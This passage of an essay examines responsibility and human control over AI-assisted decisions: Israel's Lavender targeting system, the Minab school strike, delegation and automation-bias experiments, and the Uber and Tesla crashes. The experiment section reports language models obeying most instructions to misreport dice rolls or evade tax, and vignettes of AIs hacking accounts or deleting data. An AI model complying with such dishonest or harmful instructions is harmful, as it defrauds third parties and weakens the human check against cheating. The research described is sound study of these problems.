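The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had described a similar machine in a 2021 book written under a pen name. The book's examples of telling features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. The total depended on the threshold, and one officer said that a looser definition of a Hamas operative added police officers and civil defence workers. Developers had also included civil defence workers in the training data.

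About two weeks into the war, the military checked a sample of several hundred names, judged 90% of them correct and approved Lavender for wide use. Officers said they then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man. One said he had "zero added-value as a human", according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. The officers also said the military allowed each strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, and on several occasions accepted more than 100 deaths to kill a senior commander. It often bombed targets in their homes. "It's much easier to bomb a family's home", an officer told +972 Magazine.

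One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour days, but would need more than 18 working years to spend an hour on each.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The true figure could be higher, because the sample measured whether people had links to Hamas, while the test under the law of war is whether they belonged to its armed wing or were taking part in the fighting. A civil defence worker on Hamas's payroll might count as linked to Hamas without meeting the legal test.

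### The military's answer

The military rejected this account in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of people the military may attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm separately for each strike. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

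Nobody now seriously disputes that Lavender exists. GZERO Media noted that the Israeli military had not denied it, and on 7 April a military spokesman defended using it to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets, according to UPI (2024). The military has been more open about AI at other times. It spoke of an "AI war" in 2021, according to The Conversation. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the military says it uses another system, the Gospel, to select many targets in real time.

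Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools and found that they relied on "faulty data and inexact approximations". But *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims about Lavender unless the military gives them access to its systems.

The two accounts overlap more than the denial suggests. A database that cross-references intelligence can also score people, and analysts who are required to examine each target can still spend just 20 seconds on it. The accounts conflict over whether the software predicted who was a militant and how well anyone checked the targets.

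### What meaningful human control requires

Armies often promise to keep a human "in the loop", so that no attack can go ahead unless a person acts. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* calls this requirement too loose. Operators may have little information or time, and the way the system presents its findings can bias their choice. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that a person's presence guarantees little when the system works much faster than people can.

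Campaigners therefore proposed a stricter standard, meaningful human control, under which humans remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and so are morally responsible for them. Diplomats in Geneva are still arguing about how to word such a requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned the standard into two conditions that engineers and officials could apply.

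They started from a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with severe agoraphobia may see good reason to help somebody in the street and still be unable to go out, so the process that keeps him inside does not respond to that reason. A woman who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because she chose to rely on it.

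The *tracking* condition adapts the first half of this theory. A system must respond to the facts and to the relevant human reasons. "System" here covers the operators and procedures as well as the software. For facts, the paper borrows a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose a method M reports whether children are at a target. M tracks their presence if

- M would report children if they were there, and
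- M would not report children if they were not there.

The word "would" means that a correct answer today is not enough. The paper's example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on its pictures but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking has to be reliable enough for the purpose, but not perfect.

A system responds to human reasons if a change in those reasons would change what it does. If the presence of children at a target is a reason to call off the attack, then learning that children are there has to stop it. The reasons can be those of designers or legislators rather than the operator. They can even serve a bad goal, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider meaningful human control necessary for a good system but not sufficient.

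The *tracing* condition, which adapts the second half, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be the one who acts last. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. A pilot should check before take-off whether the cockpit systems will let him do his duty. If he reasonably relied on engineers who had done their part badly, responsibility traces back to the engineers.

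### Applying the conditions to Lavender

Suppose a baker in Gaza City belongs to no armed group, but he has changed his phone twice this year and shares a WhatsApp group with a cousin who does belong to one. A process that tracked the facts would not target him. If the officers' account is right, Lavender might give him a high score, and an officer would then confirm that he was a man. That check catches a mistake only when the person marked is a woman. It can't distinguish the baker from a fighter with the same phone habits.

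An error rate of 10% might be good enough for some purposes. If analysts used the list to decide whom to investigate, they could spend two days on the baker and drop him. The same list is far too unreliable for deciding which men to bomb in their homes. What the analysts did with the list therefore matters more than the military's description of it as a "database".

Now suppose the baker really is a junior militant and has five children at home. If commanders had already accepted up to 15 deaths for a man of his rank, learning about the children would change nothing, even though the law of war treats the danger to them as important. If commanders weighed each strike separately, as the military says they did, learning about the children could have led them to wait until he went out.

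A defender could answer that Lavender tracked its commanders' reasons very well, since they wanted many targets quickly. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to the *relevant* moral reasons, and sparing civilians is surely one. They admit that people can accept this condition and still disagree about which reasons are relevant, so a general and a human rights lawyer might apply it to the same strike and reach opposite conclusions.

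Responsibility is hard to trace to the officer who approved the baker's name. He might have known the overall error rate, but in 20 seconds he could not find out why Lavender had marked this man. Lavender's developers presumably understood the scores better, but may not have known how commanders would use them. The case is stronger for the commanders who approved the system after the sample check because, like the woman with the coin, they chose what to rely on. If the officers' account is right, they knew how often Lavender was wrong and how many names it produced, and they could have found out how little time reviewers spent.

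So on the officers' account, Lavender fails the tracking condition but may well meet the tracing condition. Meaningful human control requires both, so Lavender was not under it. People could still be held responsible for using it that way, though mostly not the officers who approved the names. Those officers keep some responsibility because they knew how little they were checking, but they also described superiors shouting at them for more targets.

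### Who decided?

The military called its information systems "merely tools for analysts". For Harari, the user of a tool decides how to use it. The test of a decision in the AlphaGo match was whose evaluation determined the outcome when nobody had fixed it beforehand, and the two accounts of Lavender give different answers to that question.

| Question | The officers' account | The military's account |
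|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a militant? | Developers chose the examples and commanders the threshold | The law of war and military directives define it |
| Is this man one? | Lavender's score settles it, apart from a quick check of his sex | An analyst settles it after an independent examination |
| How many bystanders may die? | Commanders set a number in advance | Commanders judge each strike |

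According to the officers, a lower score would have saved the baker, but having a different officer on duty probably would not have. Lavender determined which men went on the list, while commanders decided how long the list was and how many other people could die. The officer's approval made the choice official but had little influence on it. Lavender was an agent in the thin sense, even though a human had to approve every name.

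To judge whether Lavender or its human reviewers decided, we need to see which names the reviewers rejected and what evidence they had. The label "decision support" only describes the formal procedure, which is the same whether an analyst spends 20 seconds or two days on a name. A high approval rate would not settle the question either, since careful reviewers would approve almost every name on a nearly perfect list. But if one name in ten is wrong, they should reject about one in ten, and mostly the incorrect ones.

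### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, though other counts are higher. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Keaten, 2026) reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says the Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November.

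US officials openly say they used AI to choose targets in the war on Iran. The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications in one display. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system identifies targets, suggests which unit should strike them and with what weapon, and lets commanders proceed by clicking on a screen. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 in 38 days.

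Reports differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude did inside Maven. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) says it helps identify points of interest but does not create targets directly.

AI's role at Minab is still only alleged. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US Central Command declined to discuss it during the investigation. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officers and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. They thought the site probably came from a target list the military had built over decades.

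People involved in the Pentagon's review later told Bloomberg that Maven had included the school among its recommended targets and that some staff had trusted its recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the strike.

Both versions involve an outdated record. The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) describes satellite pictures, taken years before the attack, that showed new walls, separate entrances and a playground. The Decoder reports that an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets.

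This is a clear failure of tracking, whatever Maven contributed. The building had become a school, but the targeting database still listed it as a military site. Some people had the right information, but it did not change the outcome. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had also ended a programme in 2025 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Bloomberg's sources said that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the school site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

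David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He may well be right, but what that person could see and how long they had to look matter more. Finding out has been slow. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that commanders delayed a routine review of the intelligence behind the attack for months. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", because the military had a duty to take all feasible precautions even if nobody meant to hit a school.

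### Is a hurried check better than none?

The best argument for these systems compares them with people working alone, who made deadly mistakes long before AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by the overwhelmed crew. According to Ednews, an officer who used Lavender trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a grieving soldier. He said everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and "the machine did it coldly".

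Minab can also support this argument. Albergotti points out that software comparing old and new satellite pictures, or a simple internet search, could have revealed the school. If a machine's list contains fewer mistakes than a human one, even a 20-second review might be better than long deliberation by tired or vengeful people.

That may be true for each name, but the software also changes the number of names. Suppose analysts working alone produce 200 names and get 20% of them wrong, which makes 40 mistakes. With software and a hurried review, they produce 5,000 names and get only 10% wrong, which makes 500. The error rate has halved, but more than twelve times as many people are on the list by mistake. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could push the number of mistakes above 500, and experiments have tried to measure how strong it is.

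The officers said that before October 2023, several people discussed each individual target and a legal adviser signed it off, but pressure for more targets then sped up the process. Software that finds candidates in seconds could instead give analysts more time to review each one. According to RUSI's analysis, AI could improve targeting, but Israel seems to have used it more for speed than for accuracy. On that view, commanders chose to hurry the review and were not forced to by Lavender.

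Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. Without such checks, nobody can tell whether Lavender or Maven made fewer mistakes than people would have made alone. Lewis added that armies don't get AI tools with features to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

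## Experiments on people who delegate to machines

Researchers can give hundreds of people the same small task, let a machine do it for some of them, and compare how they behave. They can't make this kind of comparison for the war in Gaza, because they can't repeat it with a slower review of each target. Some experiments study people who set a machine's goal, and others study people who approve its output or judge the result afterwards.

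### Cheating at dice through a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 Americans to report ten rolls of a die and paid them one cent for each point they reported. Everyone had the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

One group reported the rolls without a machine. The others had to use a machine to report them, and they instructed it in one of three ways. The last column of the table is arithmetic, not a finding of the study.

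| Who reported | What the person had to do | Share who were honest | Share if everyone had chosen blindly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | Enter the ten results | 95% | Almost 0% |
| A machine with explicit rules | Enter the number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% | Almost 0% |
| A machine with training examples | Pick one of three sets of earlier reports: honest, partly inflated or all sixes | About 50% | 33% |
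| A machine with a broad goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% | 14% |

Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. People can't help noticing the lie when they enter a rule to report every 1 as a 6, but they can turn a dial towards profit without ever spelling it out.

People who hardly read the instructions would have produced about the same 15% figure, because only one position on the dial counted as honest. But the pattern also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers, and changing the dial's labels made no difference. Some participants may still have taken the dial's profit option as permission to be dishonest.

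People who cheated through the machine could not easily claim that they didn't know what it would do. It was a very simple program, and when the researchers asked a separate group what it would do after learning from each set of examples, the most common answers were right. People did not seek out the vaguer ways of giving instructions, but many took advantage of them to cheat when they had them. In a second study, with 801 people, everyone outside the control group could choose between using the machine and reporting for themselves. About half of them used the machine, whichever way of instructing it they had, and they were about as dishonest as the people in the first study.

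### Machines obey more often than people

People can write the same instruction to a language model as to another person, so Köbis and colleagues could compare how the two respond. They had 390 people write instructions for both. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans.

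Another 975 people then acted as the human agents, with a financial incentive to follow their instructions. When the instructions called for full cheating, about half of them refused. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 79%.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a task closer to ordinary life. People earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross as a tax. The models obeyed about 60% of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the dice and tax tasks, human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully. This time people asked machines for slightly more cheating, telling them to declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

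Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness reduced cheating by GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, but in the dice task the other three still mostly cheated. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. Such bans are hard to rely on in practice because somebody has to foresee each form of cheating to forbid it.

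These models date from 2023 and 2024, and their successors may refuse more or less often. The stakes were also tiny, at 25 cents for the most dishonest person in the dice task. People with more to gain might cheat more or worry more about getting caught. The 95% honesty rate among people who reported for themselves may also be unusually high, because the die appeared on a computer screen, which tends to make people more honest than rolling a real die in private.

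### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias has an opposite, algorithm aversion, which leads people to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for distrust of AI and automation bias in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. About half of the advice was wrong. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew most, though only 25 of the 9,000 answered the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

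Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. These figures understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI's advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

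The cadets' results may reflect more than their training, because they also took the test three years later, when many more people had used AI. The public got only 52% of the practice pictures right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice, so some of the apparent automation bias may have been sensible.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of trials. Only about half of the advice was correct, so this would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct suggestions. The count probably includes many trials in which people had been right from the start and had nothing to change. Algorithm aversion is clearer in the case of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian,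 but the crew rejected the identification.

Professionals make such mistakes in their own field too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and correct advice led them to fix a wrong one in 29, so by this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure made the errors from automation bias larger but not more frequent.

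Other studies suggest that the effect depends heavily on the reviewer's situation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer mistakes when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine relied on online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The evidence was much weaker among experts doing their usual work.

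Software could also withhold a prediction when its confidence is low, an approach called selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this approach reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led to more missed cases.

The experts and the cadets formed their own judgment before they saw the machine's, which gave them a great advantage over the officers who reviewed Lavender's names. Those officers started from the machine's answer, even if Kahn and colleagues are right that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

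### Whom observers blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about an AI system that hacked bank accounts for its user. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, 50 participants rated the AI's blame at an average of 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. In a second experiment, with about 160 people, those who read that the user had also told the AI to hack rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. Those who read that the AI had chosen the goal as well as the means blamed it no more than those who read that it had chosen only the means.

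So observers care a lot about who chose the means, and Harari relies on this point when he says that nobody told Facebook's algorithms to spread hatred. But observers don't treat people and machines alike. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack, the human got a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for the AI that made the same choice in the second experiment.

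They also added a developer who had released the AI without testing its security. Adding the developer lowered participants' ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. Participants considered the developer about as much a cause of the theft as the AI, so people who blame a machine can evidently still blame the company that made it.

To test whether delegating to a machine protects the person who delegates, *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) compared it with delegating to another human in a simplified laboratory setting. It found that observers may judge people more leniently after a bad outcome if they had delegated to a machine, but the people who delegated did not exploit this leniency. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) found that people generally blamed machines themselves about as much as humans or companies, except that an AI received less blame when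 it caused harm than when it took the same risk without causing harm.

Jurors in American courts can divide fault only among legal persons, such as people and companies, so any fault they would have assigned to an AI goes to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as one where an AI deletes a business's data. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault. The researchers then told everyone that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

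Three participants had each assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One of them moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another raised all the other shares roughly in proportion. The third chose 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user, so the company's share fell. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share of the fault, the third participant's second verdict would reduce the award from $90,000 to $75,000.

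In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user. Scaling up all the other shares in proportion would also do this, and the victim or the user received more than that in only 26 verdicts. These numbers are small, and they come from people who had read a short description online, without lawyers or other jurors to argue with.

### Does the word "agent" protect companies?

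Brookings, an American think tank, warns that saying a system "decided" makes responsibility look more ambiguous than saying a company configured, tested and deployed it. Three experiments on wording give only mixed support for this warning.

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, described an art-making AI to some people as an artist's tool and to others as an artist in its own right. The second group assigned less responsibility to the artist who used it, and more to both the AI and the technologist who created it. Here, calling AI an agent shifted responsibility towards its developer, the opposite of what Brookings fears.

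Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", which had recommended a dangerous home cure. One version described Dr. A.I. as making an error, and the other described it as generating a recommendation. In their statistical model, the first wording appeared to make students hold the company less responsible. But the company's average rating was slightly higher with that wording, at 72 out of 100 compared with 69. Because the result depends so much on the model, the study needs to be repeated with more participants.

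Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a larger experiment with 815 people. Most of them read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, written either with or without descriptions of the software in human terms. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms. The wording made little or no difference to their rankings.

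To check that one reading session could change opinions at all, Hou and colleagues gave another group articles about AI catastrophes. The articles made people more negative about AI's effect on society but left the rankings of users and developers almost unchanged, so the rankings may be too coarse to pick up a small effect. Years of hearing that AI "decides" could also change opinions more than one session does.

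People's beliefs about an AI may affect how they assign responsibility more than whether they call it an agent or a tool. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI gave it more of the responsibility and the company less, though this was only a correlation among 180 people. On average, participants gave the AI just 8% of the responsibility. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, people gave an AI driving assistant part of the responsibility for what happened on the road, even though most of them called it a tool when asked.

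### Setting the goal and signing off

The dice experiments are evidence that a person can set a machine's goal without keeping full moral control of the outcome. Armies and companies often assume that setting the goal or approving the result is enough to keep it. A person who turns the dial to profit is to blame for the lies that follow, because she could foresee them. But she never has to decide on any particular lie, and many people who would not lie themselves seem willing to cheat this way. Another person asked to lie for her might well refuse, and she usually loses this check too when she delegates to a machine.

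The value of human approval depends largely on what the reviewer can see. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. If reviewers were as easily misled as the public in the aircraft test, they would accept about 18 of the wrong ones against their own first judgment. Reviewers like the cadets would accept about eight. Both groups would also accept some wrong recommendations because they had made the same mistake as the machine. Review is still a useful check in this case, but only because people in the test could look at the aircraft themselves. A reviewer who sees only the machine's conclusion can't tell which 100 are wrong, however careful he is. His approval gives the organisation someone to hold accountable but doesn't reduce the number of mistakes.

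In both cases, whoever designs the procedure helps determine what the machine is told to do. Köbis and colleagues recommend against any way of instructing machines that makes it easier for people to claim they didn't know what the machine would do. A firm that gives its sales staff a profit dial instead of written rules makes it easier for them to cheat, and it shares the blame with whoever turns the dial.

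## Self-driving cars: who answers when software drives

The safety driver of a self-driving test car can see for herself what is in the road, whereas the officers who reviewed Lavender's names reportedly had little besides its output. The driver's difficulty is that she must keep watching for hours while the car almost always drives correctly, then react within a second or two when it doesn't.

Rafaela Vasquez supervised self-driving test cars for Uber. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, the Volvo she was supervising hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. It was the first time a self-driving test car had killed anyone.

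### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Uber's software sorted each object into a class, such as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal Uber had assigned to its class. A vehicle's usual goal, for example, was to continue along its lane.

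Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions and started again. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as standing still.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
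| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer around her, and the software suppresses braking |
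| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software had plenty of time to predict Herzberg's path, but it kept discarding her earlier positions, which would have shown somebody crossing the road. It never classed her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it assigned the goal of crossing only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. Uber knew that people crossed elsewhere, because it used motorised dummies to train its safety drivers to watch for them.

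### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that weren't there. They defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for braking that built up faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, without warning the driver, while it checked the hazard and she had a chance to take over. After that second, it would brake up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the software was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to make the collision less severe.

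The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of what this cost. At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was doing 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police tests found that it could slow by about 9 metres per second squared on that road. The distance it needed to stop was therefore

v² / 2a = 19.3² / (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres

Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit Herzberg, but at a much lower speed than 39 mph.

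The Volvo also had its own factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber's design switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system over the other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's crossing. Its braking avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the scene with a dummy, and the car either missed it or slowed significantly before hitting it.

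The software selected the car's response based on its own classifications, and nobody at Uber had made a decision about Herzberg. But people had chosen the one-second delay and the rule against braking only to make a crash less severe. Matthias's lung cancer system was tuned to accept false alarms so that it would miss very few tumours. Uber made the opposite trade-off and relied on one person in the driver's seat to catch whatever the software missed.

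### What the driver was doing

While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where, according to the NTSB, she had put her phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. Her account was streaming a television show throughout. Newsday (2023) reported that her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read a work messaging program on another phone. In either case she was not watching the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which was probably enough to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly.

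The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised several of Uber's choices that had made such a failure more likely:

- In autumn 2017 Uber cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining person had to note unusual events on a tablet as well as watch the road.
- Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors seldom looked at the video. When they did, over ten months, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones.
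- The self-driving division had no safety department, and the manager responsible for safety had no background in it.

The NTSB calls the underlying problem automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias. People stop monitoring a system because it seldom fails. As the automation gets better, its supervisor becomes less likely to notice a failure. The NTSB says research on people's ability to monitor automation consistently shows that "humans are very poor at this task".

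Uber resumed testing nine months later with two people in each car and a camera that raised an alert when the driver looked away. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, allowed for people crossing the road anywhere, and no longer delayed braking. In Uber's simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. These fixes look easier in hindsight than they were, but only others at Uber, not Vasquez, could make them.

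### One guilty plea

The NTSB does not assign blame, and American law bars its reports from lawsuits over damages. Prosecutors had to decide whether to bring criminal charges. The local office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. She sent Vasquez's case back for further review and asked for an expert to establish what a person in the driver's seat would have seen.

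Prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that a crash was inevitable once Uber had put her in the car alone.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people can play a similar role in automated systems, except that they protect the technology. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the moral and legal blame, even if they had little control over what happened.

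Elish's main examples involve older kinds of automation. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor, and managers had ignored a filter that kept clogging. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had spent years letting a computer do most of the flying, had to take over when flying was hardest, and they lost control of the plane.

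The idea of a moral crumple zone doesn't fit every accident. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not have known, because the machine indicated that it had delivered no dose. By the time the public heard about the overdoses, investigators had spent months on the case and traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are more likely straight after a widely publicised accident, and where the system worked as designed but the design depended on a person to intervene.

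The Tempe crash fits that description well. The software followed its braking rules. Within days of the crash, before anyone had analysed those rules, Tempe's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

The crumple zone idea fits Vasquez's case less well on the question of control. Elish defines the crumple zone as a person who gets blame despite having limited control, but Vasquez had a brake pedal, a clear view and enough time, unlike a pilot baffled by contradictory instruments. If she had looked up and reacted a second too late, the case for calling her a crumple zone would be much stronger. I think she deserved some blame, and excusing her completely would mean also excusing any lorry driver who watches television on an empty motorway.

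Elish does explain how unevenly the criminal consequences fell. Uber had caught 18 drivers on their phones with only occasional checks, so it could expect that others were doing the same. Its position was like that of the planners of 500 strikes, who cannot know which strike will go wrong but can be confident that some will. Vasquez was responsible for one night's inattention, and Uber for a procedure that made inattention likely and had almost no other safeguard against a death. The NTSB published the technology's failures in detail and Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime over the crash.

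### A jury divides the fault

A civil jury can hold both the driver and the company responsible. On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the traffic ahead, but the driver must still watch the road. The car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who had both been standing beside the Chevrolet.

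In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses, at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee won't pay his 67% share of the compensatory damages because he had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant (The Express Tribune, *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash*, 2025).

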